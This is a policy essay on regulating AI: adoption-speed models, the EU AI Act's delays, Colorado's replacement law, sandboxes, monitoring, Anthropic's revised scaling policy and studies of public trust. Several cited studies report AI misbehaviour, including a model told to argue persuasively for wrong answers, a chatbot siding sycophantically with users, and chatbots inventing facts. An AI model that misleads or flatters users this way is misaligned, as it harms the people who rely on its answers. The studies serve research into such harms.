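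*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, examines how quickly a society should adopt a risky new technology. In their model, the technology raises productivity in many sectors but may cause a disaster. People become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without one. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot return to the old one.

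Under these assumptions, adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up as growing confidence justifies wider use. Faster technical progress can justify slower adoption if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, because a disaster would then destroy more. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage. In the two-period example, a company that keeps the whole benefit but pays for only a quarter of the harm would expect to gain 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7 per period, so it would release the system to everyone. Regulation that treats every sector alike helps but generally cannot produce the best path, because mistakes are more dangerous in some sectors than in others.

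Joshua Gans reached a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) by changing the assumption about how society learns. If people discover harms through use, faster adoption generally becomes more attractive because it reveals problems sooner, especially when society can reverse the adoption. Each of the two papers may be right about different systems, so a government has to ask whether it would learn about a particular harm from laboratory work, the passage of time or use.

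*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, examines which rules would bring private decisions closer to what is best for society. Neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone. Liability gives developers a reason to act on test results, and when tests were cheap, combining mandatory testing with liability for harm came close to the best result, even if a developer could not pay for all the damage.

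### Where the models fail

Some harms appear too late for a trial to catch them. If the damage in the two-period example became visible only after both periods, q would be zero. Regulators would never withdraw the system, and the value of a full release would fall from 6 to −4. Longer trials help, and so does tracking early signs of harm. Utah, for instance, could check whether patients' blood pressure is under control instead of waiting to count strokes. But an early sign is useful only if it reliably predicts the later harm.

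Other harms are irreversible even at a small scale. The example assumes that a tenth of the users cause a tenth of the damage. That is reasonable for prescription renewals, but if a developer publishes a model's weights, one copy in the wrong hands may be enough to cause all of it. If a trial with 10% of users could do as much damage as a full release, its first period would be worth 1 − 0.2 × 60 = −11, and the total would be −3 even with perfect monitoring. If the damage continued after regulators discovered it, the total would be −15. A developer can still release such a model in stages by first running it on its own servers, where the developer can cut off access.

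Rivals may also refuse to wait. Kolt (2024) argues that leading AI companies face strong pressure to outpace their competitors. If one company limits itself to 10% of users and a rival sells an equally risky system to the other 90%, society loses 2 in the first period instead of 0.2. A rule that binds both companies solves this problem within one country but not between countries. Still, a government that waits can learn from one that does not, if someone monitors the early users and publishes the results. Other American states can study Utah's pilot without risking their own patients.

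Finally, nobody can put a reliable number on some harms. The 0.2 in the example is invented, and the best choice depends on it.

| Chance that the system is harmful | Full release that nobody can reverse | Full release with withdrawal | 10% trial with perfect monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 13 | 9.4 |
| 0.2 | −4 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | −16 | −1 | 6.2 |

Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 should prefer a full release with the power to withdraw, while someone who puts it at 0.2 should prefer the trial. Experts on advanced AI disagree by far more than this. The trial's value changes least across the three rows, so it appeals to a government that distrusts all the estimates. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that still work when their assumptions are wrong, although the trial depends on good monitoring.

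The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. A loss of 60 counts the same whether it is spread over a whole population or falls on a few thousand families whom the state wrongly accuses of fraud. A government may reasonably refuse to impose the second kind of loss even when the total is positive.

Unforeseen risks are even harder to weigh, because the calculation needs the probability of a harm that nobody has identified. Regulators cannot test their monitors by planting a fault that nobody has thought of. Open complaint channels and detailed logs give them some chance of noticing such a fault, but they cannot know how good that chance is. They therefore have reason to keep the power to withdraw a system long after its trial ends without an alarm.

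## Rules written before technical standards exist

Before a regulator can withdraw a faulty system, somebody has to decide what counts as a fault. Legislators seldom know enough about a new technology to define faults in detail, so they often state the aim in general terms. The EU's AI Act, whose current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". People must be able to oversee these systems effectively, and the provider must judge any remaining risk acceptable. The Act doesn't specify what error rate would be appropriate for a credit model or how many of the model's mistakes an effective overseer should catch.

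Standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and in the EU these are mainly CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose committees write technical standards at the European Commission's request. Companies do not have to follow the standards, but if a system conforms to one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, regulators must presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. The EU has regulated toys and many other products this way since the 1980s.

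A good standard usually records what engineers have learned from failures. American engineers published their first national code for steam boilers in 1915, after decades of explosions, one of which killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Massachusetts in 1905. By the time they published the code, they knew a great deal about which seams and valves failed. The committees writing AI standards have much less evidence. For example, there is no good evidence that human overseers reduce discrimination in a working decision system, so nobody can say from experience how much training or time an overseer needs. Companies also put off building safeguards until they know what the standards will require, so the committees can't learn from those safeguards while writing the standards.

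### The EU's postponed duties

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. They produced the first standard in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

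That first standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. Such a standard can require a company to record and review its system's errors without deciding how many errors are too many, which may be why the committees finished it first.

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying them until the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with final dates after which they would apply regardless. Parliament and the member states kept the final dates and dropped the link to standards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original start date.

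| EU rule | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox serving each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None (new in 2026) | 2 December 2026 |

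The delay also exempts more systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A bank that starts using a new credit model in November 2027 could keep using that version indefinitely without meeting the new requirements. This gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline and then avoid improving them. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030, so a benefits agency could run an older fraud model for almost four more years without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements.

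### Prudence or retreat in Brussels

According to the amending law's preamble, the EU delayed the rules because the standards and the appointment of national regulators were late, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without good reason. A bank that had built its compliance system in early 2026 might have had to rebuild it when the standards arrived. Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

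Others see a retreat under pressure from industry. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay that November. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the changes reflect a growing political debate about balancing innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

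The delay has also disappointed people who think the Act is too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only give the EU more time.

The standards were late, which was a reason for delay regardless of what companies wanted. But the EU does not always wait for standards. The same law bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of people without their consent, unless the provider has taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. No harmonised standard defines that phrase, yet the ban took effect within five months. Legislators seem to have accepted vague wording when the harm was obvious and few respectable companies would defend the product.

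### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law of any American state. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Employers, banks and other users had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact. The law referred to existing guides, such as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, for judging whether a programme was reasonable. That framework helps an organisation look for problems, but it sets no numerical limit on disparity between groups.

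Governor Jared Polis signed the bill "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and urged industry and others to help "fine tune" it before it took effect. A week later, business groups complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that legislators had left "the overwhelming majority" of their concerns unaddressed, and warned of harm to the state's economy.

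The act was due to take effect in February 2026. Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation* reports that the first amendment to the act delayed enforcement by several months but left the safeguards unchanged. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* gives the new date as 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while the case continued.

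Legislators introduced a replacement four days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that it passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and that Polis signed it on 14 May. From 1 January 2027, anyone who uses an automated system to materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance or similar matters must:

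- tell people that they are dealing with such a system;
- explain its role in plain language within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone;
- let that person correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful review by a human.

Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action.

A comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that the new law drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Supporters call this refinement. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its results. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, one sponsor says the bill reflects "years of work to find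 the right policy framework". Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* also describes several years of negotiation, but adds that many in the technology industry had warned the first act would drive companies out of the state.

Both descriptions are partly right. The new duties help people whom a computer rejected because of a mistake in their file, though Colorado could have created these duties without repealing the old act. But an applicant whose postcode counts against her has no wrong data to correct, and the human who reviews her case will see only her application. The abandoned duties were meant to make the company look for patterns across many applicants. Impact assessments have never been properly tested, so Colorado may not have lost much protection, but it lost the chance to find out how well they work when legislators repealed the act before it took effect.

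The argument has since moved to the details. The Colorado attorney general must adopt rules on parts of the law before it takes effect, according to his office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. At the October hearing, the consumer group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve more months, or for a phased schedule that starts with the most important duties. Its submission, Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), objects that the attorney general has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Such a promise does not bind him later and gives companies little to plan around. xAI's lawsuit could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced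 by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Regulatory sandboxes

The EU and Colorado both changed their AI rules before anyone had seen them work. Legislators can instead write a rule that changes as evidence comes in. This requires someone to measure something relevant. The rule must also state what result triggers a response, name a person with the power to respond, and set a date by which that person must review the evidence.

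In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Utah's prescription pilot is one example. In the EU's version, the company and the regulator agree on a plan, which may include testing under real-world conditions.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-studied sandbox to financial firms in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox and were more likely to survive. This is good evidence that sandboxes help companies, but it does not show whether customers were safer.

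Regulators may find it hard to be strict with a company they have invited into a sandbox. The AI Act makes this harder by listing faster access to the EU market among the sandboxes' aims. When a trial ends, the regulator writes a report on what it learned, but can publish it only if the company agrees. A company whose product failed has little reason to agree, although a report on a failure would be the most useful kind for a standards committee.

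The timing is also poor. EU countries have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, four months before the first high-risk duties begin. A six-month trial starting at the deadline would end after those duties took effect.

### Review and expiry clauses

A review clause requires someone to reconsider a law at set times. Such a clause is weak because the reviewer can look at the evidence and change nothing. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the Act's list of banned practices once a year, and the 2026 amendments cite this clause in adding the ban on sexual images. The clause gave legislators an occasion to act, but the amendments also cite the rapid spread of "nudification" apps, so the ban might have come without it.

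An expiry clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule lapses unless they renew it. Congress included one in its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons and let the ban lapse ten years later. In a 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department, Christopher Koper and his colleagues judged that it was too early to say how the ban had affected gun crime, partly because the law exempted the millions of weapons and magazines people already owned, so any effect would appear slowly. The EU's exemption for older AI systems could make the AI Act similarly hard to evaluate in 2030.

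Expiry dates also favour whoever benefits when legislators do nothing. Colorado has used this to make its law stricter over time by ending the duty to give companies 60 days to fix a violation in 2030, unless companies persuade the legislature to extend that duty. If the whole law expired in 2030 instead, companies that disliked it would only have to block its renewal. The date doesn't depend on evidence in either case, so someone has to start collecting evidence several years earlier.

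### Permits that widen by stages

A staged permit lets a company do more as it builds a record. California issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a person at the wheel, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. The state quickly restricted what both Cruise and Waymo could do, but it let Waymo return to freeways in July 2026 before anyone had shown that Waymo's software fix worked.

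A company gains from reaching each new stage and may press for it before the evidence is strong. Numerical targets help only if they are large enough. If a state let cars drive without a safety driver after 50,000 miles with no injury crash, their injury crash rate could still, by the rule of three, be as high as 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in the cities where Waymo operates.

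Utah's prescription pilot expands based on the number of patients checked, with no minimum accuracy required. Without a minimum, officials would have to decide how much disagreement between physicians and the software is too much after seeing the results, when hospitals might already rely on the service.

### Monitoring after release

Some rules require a company to keep checking its product after release, and vaccines show how well this can work. American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in August 1998. Trials had given slight evidence that it might cause a rare bowel obstruction, so officials watched for this in the national reporting system. By July 1999 they had 15 reports and told doctors to stop using the vaccine during an investigation. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the risk at about one in 10,000 infants, which is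 too rare for most trials to establish.

Officials knew which harm to look for and roughly how often it occurred in unvaccinated babies. They also had one national system for reports and could act before the cause was certain. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, but leaves most of the measuring to the providers. An earlier version required the Commission to impose a common template for monitoring plans. The 2026 amendments replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due in September 2027, to give companies more flexibility.

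Flexible plans may suit each company better, but they make it harder to compare systems. If one bank counts the customers who complain about its credit model and another rechecks a random sample of refusals, a regulator can't tell whose model is worse. Providers also depend on the companies using their systems for much of the data, since the bank has the records of who repaid a loan.

Colorado has taken a more promising approach with chatbots. Under a separate law that also takes effect in January 2027, chatbot operators must report each year to the attorney general, who can demand any measurements needed to judge whether their safeguards work. The attorney general could require every operator to run the same set of test conversations about self-harm. California's SB 243 counts referrals to crisis services, which don't show whether safeguards work. But Colorado will learn little from its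 law if the attorney general asks for numbers that are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Companies have also written rules for themselves. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to put stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. These commitments suit unforeseen developments fairly well, because the developer has to know how to recognise a capability but not when it will arrive.

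Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023. If a model could help people make dangerous weapons, for example, the company would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

The policy did change what Anthropic did. Anthropic (2026) writes that it built better classifiers to comply and activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own work, but outsiders have tested the classifiers, and California, New York and the EU now require some developers to publish safety frameworks.

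On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contains the commitment to pause. The announcement does not use the word "pause" and calls the change a restructuring. One reason it gives is that the thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

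Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. It writes that governments instead moved slowly and came to put competitiveness first. It now thinks that one company may be unable to provide the safeguards needed at the policy's highest levels, and cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

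The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding", and grades its own progress toward them. It also promises a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. GovAI notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguards.

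Critics mostly object that a promise is of little use if the company can drop it when it becomes expensive. In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, readers argue over whether anyone had ever promised to pause alone. One commenter concedes that an early essay on such commitments relied on government action and discussed escape clauses. But the essay also included a promise to delay "if needed", and the commenter thinks it would be odd if that meant only if competitors delayed too. A discussion under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a harsher critic, who would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy.

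Anthropic's argument about competitors is stronger than its argument about ambiguous tests. Ambiguous tests are a real problem, but by its own account the company responded to them by adding the safeguards anyway, so ambiguity alone did not make the old policy unworkable. But if one company cannot achieve a safeguard alone, promising to pause until it exists means stopping indefinitely, perhaps while less careful rivals continue. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September shows that a company can stop alone for a short time, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping indefinitely.

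But that argument was available in 2023, when Anthropic already expected some later safeguards to be beyond a single company. The commitment had a measure and a trigger, though both were imprecise. Its main weakness was that the company enforcing the rule could also rewrite it. By July 2026, Anthropic had published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Frequent revision lets a policy keep up with the technology far better than a statute can, but outsiders have to trust that each change reflects new evidence rather than a new business plan.

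### Requiring a test before anyone knows the answer

A government can write a useful rule about human oversight without knowing which kind works. It could require every large employer that uses hiring software to plant 200 known errors among a year's ordinary cases and report how many its reviewers catch. An outside body would choose the errors so the employer could not make them easy. If reviewers caught fewer than 80%, a named regulator could order the employer to improve the review or stop using the software. With 200 planted errors, a result near 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify reviewers who approve nearly everything.

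The 80% would be a guess at first, so the law should also set a date, perhaps two years later, by which the regulator must revise it using the results. If 500 employers took part, the first year would produce 100,000 tested decisions. A standards committee could then compare employers that gave reviewers two minutes per case with employers that gave them ten. It could also compare employers that showed reviewers the software's score before they decided with employers that showed it afterwards. The regulator could assign some of these arrangements at random to separate their effects from other differences between employers.

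## When trust in an AI system is warranted

An employer can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some among ordinary cases, but people who claim a benefit or ask a chatbot about a rash can't run a test like that. They have to rely on a system they can't check or do without it, and their trust in it may have little to do with how well it works.

### Trust that a system will keep a commitment

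Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, start from trust between people. One person trusts another if they believe the other will act in their interest and accept being vulnerable to what the other does. Trust therefore requires risk. Someone who asks a chatbot to name a capital city they already know isn't trusting it, because a wrong answer wouldn't harm them.

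On this account, trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep a "contract", a stated or implied commitment to behave in some way. A system is trustworthy with respect to a commitment if it can keep it. "I trust this system" is therefore incomplete until the speaker adds what they trust it to do.

Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, one can imagine making the system worse and ask whether people would trust it less. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a polished interface. Well-funded developers often produce both good models and polished interfaces, so people who trust systems with polished interfaces will often be right. But they would still trust such a system if its model got worse, so their trust is unwarranted even while the model works well. Warranted trust therefore needs evidence that would have looked worse if the system were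 worse. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, when a system's inability to keep a commitment causes it.

A claimant may rely on a benefits system to calculate her payment correctly, treat her like applicants of other nationalities, and let her correct a mistake. Because the Dutch tax office's model used nationality, it would have broken the second of these commitments even if it had been good at finding incorrect forms. Claimants can seldom choose another system, so their trust shows mainly in whether they apply and whether they check the result.

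A chatbot's commitments are vaguer. A user may expect accurate information, candid opinions and privacy, while the company promises none of these in its terms of service. Like the polished interface, fluent writing can lead users to trust a system without good reason, since a model can word a false answer as smoothly as a true one.

### What surveys of trust measure

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The university team conducted the research independently, but KPMG, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI, paid for part of it. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% used AI regularly. Many also relied on AI output without checking its accuracy (66%)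 and made mistakes in their work because of AI (56%).

People's stated trust in AI is therefore a poor guide to how far they rely on it. The 46% also combines trust in different things, because the researchers asked each person about one of four subjects, chosen at random: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources or AI in general.

Other surveys ask about the people in charge of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) report American polls from early in the year. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), written for the polling centre AP-NORC, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) report three more from the autumn.

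| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% had little or none |
| Pew Research Center | The same | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US adult citizens, February and March | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% said "too little" |
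| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published in September | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% had "not so much" or none |
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, September | Which party would handle AI better | 39% trusted neither |
| Navigator Research | Americans, published in October | Whether they want more or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |

The wording of such questions matters. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that 47% of Americans did not trust their country to regulate AI effectively. When Pew asked about "confidence" instead, 62% had little or none in 2024 and 67% in 2026. The change in wording is a more likely explanation for the lower 2025 figure than a temporary improvement in opinion.

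Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed people in 25 countries about whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

These answers depend heavily on politics. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, against 17% of those with an unfavourable view. Between 2024 and 2026, when the US presidency changed hands, the share with little or no confidence in the US government on AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Party loyalty probably explains more of these shifts than anything people learned about the regulators' work. Surveys cannot show whether the distrust is deserved.

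### How people respond to a failure

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive, and it cut one woman's allotment from 56 hours a week to 32. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) had 205 people read a news article about her. Half read the true account, and the rest read a version in which a person replaced the algorithm. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm used in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated a Kentucky state employee. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the employee.

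Longoni and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly in 13 studies with 3,724 participants, including one with technology workers. Parents who read about a faulty algorithm in Michigan said they would be less likely to apply for family benefits in their own state, if it used an algorithm, than parents who read the equivalent story about a person. Everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, so part of the gap could reflect an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes. But the gap shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19 when the researchers told people that such algorithms vary greatly. This suggests that people judged one algorithm by another because they thought algorithms were all alike.

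That inference is sometimes reasonable, because two states may buy the same software, but it is unfair to a state whose system has nothing in common with the faulty one.

Judgements of character can spread in the same way. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work. They thought worse of AI systems in general when the assistant was a named AI, but not of humans in general when it was a named human. An earlier experiment, which compared chatbot assistants with human personal assistants, found no such difference, so the double standard may depend on how broad a group people are asked to judge.

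Failures can also leave trust in AI unchanged, particularly when there is a person to blame. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. Failure reduced their trust in the technician but had no significant effect on their trust in the AI. A study of that size could miss a small effect, but the result fits Ben Green's warning that an agency can blame the overseer for a faulty system.

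*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users about false statements they had seen chatbots make up. Of these users, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. One participant had become "a bit suspicious" but used ChatGPT as much as before.

Users may lose less trust in a chatbot over bias than over made-up facts. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted users' comments on three kinds of chatbot error. Users called the error minor in 40% of comments on a biased answer and 18% of comments on a factual error, but they also called it major more often for the biased answer (19% versus 9%). About 18% of comments on an invented answer expressed complete or future loss of trust, a reaction the study did not record for bias. If users dismiss bias even when they see it, companies will face little pressure from them to fix it.

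People also read too much into an AI's failures at tasks humans find easy and its successes at tasks humans find hard, according to a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). A user who sees a chatbot solve a difficult equation may then trust it too much with a simple question about a bus timetable.

### Following advice that is always wrong

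Jacovi and Miller propose testing how much trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, changing how trustworthy the system actually is, and measuring their trust again. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had felt unsure about, and the model always argued against the student's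 original answer.

Students adopted an AI adviser's answer 95% of the time if it had been right four times, 80% if it had been right twice, and 61% if it had been wrong every time. Because the students were so unsure, about 40% would have switched by chance. Their trust therefore responded to the adviser's record, but not enough. In a questionnaire afterwards, students with the consistently wrong adviser recognised that it had often been wrong, yet most had just followed it again.

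When Jones and colleagues stopped telling students the correct answers, a model's record no longer reliably affected whether students followed its advice. Without feedback, they followed a consistently wrong model 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time. With feedback, they followed the wrong model 21% of the time and the right one 67%. In the first experiment, the model was no less persuasive when arguing for a false answer, so students could not tell from its arguments alone that the answer was wrong.

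An ordinary chatbot is not instructed to mislead and will be right far more often, so these percentages are not estimates of how often people follow bad advice in daily life. The finding about feedback applies more broadly. A user who asks about a tax rule may learn years later that the answer was wrong, and someone who asks whether to leave a job may never find out whether the advice was good.

### What a certificate can add

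People who can't judge a system themselves may rely on someone who can. Jacovi and Miller distinguish trust based on a system's reasoning, which the user must understand and find sound, from trust based on its behaviour. To judge behaviour, a user can draw on an expert's opinion, data from real use or results on a test set. Certificates and audits mostly present these kinds of evidence, but the user then has to decide whether to trust the certifier.

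How much a certificate adds depends on how many faulty systems would fail to get one. Let b be the share of systems that are sound, s the share of sound systems that pass, and f the share of faulty ones that pass. The chance that a certified system is sound is then:

b × s / [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

Suppose half of all benefits systems are sound and a certifier passes 95% of those. If it passes only 10% of the faulty ones, a certified system has about a 90% chance of being sound. If it passes 80% of the faulty ones, the chance is about 54%, barely above the 50% chance before certification. A claimant may see no difference between the two certifiers' certificates, but a regulator could compare the certifiers by sending them systems with known faults and publishing how many each one rejects.

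Even a strict certifier can test the wrong thing. Jacovi and Miller write that a test supports trust only if its data represent the cases the system will handle, those cases have not changed much since the test, and the test measures what was promised. A certificate for good management is weak evidence that a claimant's payment is correct, and one issued before a major update may not apply to the current software. New York's bias audits have shown that an audit can leave out a great deal when the employer hires the auditor.

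A claimant can rarely use published test results or a safety case directly. They help indirectly, because a journalist, a rival company or a researcher can look for flaws and warn everyone else. One competent reader may be enough if the results are detailed and the warning reaches the people affected.

It is unclear whether users respond to certificates. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), about software that gives investment advice, reviews earlier studies, some of which found that labels had no effect on trust. Another study reported that labels raised trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. If that holds generally, labels mainly increase trust in the less trustworthy systems.

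In the interviews in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a responsible authority and people's own experience of a system seemed to influence trust most. The authority can help only if it is competent and independent. Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts from outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI. Certifiers can also lose trust quickly. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that users' trust was fragile when labels were wrong.

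### When a safeguard raises trust more than safety

A safeguard can make people less safe if it leads them to check the system's answers less often. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong answers in every 1,000, and its users check half of all answers and catch every error in those, so 50 errors get through. The developer then adds a safeguard that cuts the wrong answers to 90, but users, reassured, check only a fifth of answers, and 72 errors get through. At that rate of checking, the safeguard would need to cut the wrong answers to about 62 to leave users no worse off.

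Some evidence suggests that people give weak safeguards too much credit. In one of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, 304 people rated how likely an algorithm, a person, or an algorithm under a person's oversight was to miscalculate disability benefits after an earlier failure. The average ratings were 5.39, 4.60 and 4.30, respectively. Mentioning a human overseer removed the extra suspicion of the algorithm, though participants had no evidence that the overseer caught any mistakes. Jacovi and Miller also cite a case in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

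These studies measure expectations and confidence, and neither tests whether a real safeguard led people to check less and suffer more harm. A government that introduces a certificate could test this by recording, before and after, how often users check the system's answers and how many errors reach them.

Warning labels can lower people's trust in a chatbot without detectably reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner saying the chatbot was AI, the kind of notice that California's SB 243 can require, had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but they remained about as convinced that they were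 right and about as unwilling to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation in how right people felt.

The warning lowered users' trust, so it did not mislead them about the chatbot's quality. But it could mislead legislators, who might see that users had become more sceptical and assume they were better protected. Ibrahim and colleagues call this "a false sense of protection" and recommend improving the chatbot's behaviour itself.

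### Raising trust or making distrust possible

Many governments and companies want safeguards to raise trust so that more people will use AI. In 2020 a US executive order on AI in government made public trust one of its aims. A chart in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that countries with high trust in AI, such as India and Nigeria, also report more use of it at work. This gives some support to the idea that trust leads to use, but use may equally lead to trust, or young and optimistic populations may have more of both.

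The best argument for this view is that undeserved distrust does harm. A parent who reads about Michigan's algorithm and so does not apply for benefits in a state with a sound system loses money her family needs. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, passengers who avoid them out of fear may be choosing the more dangerous ride.

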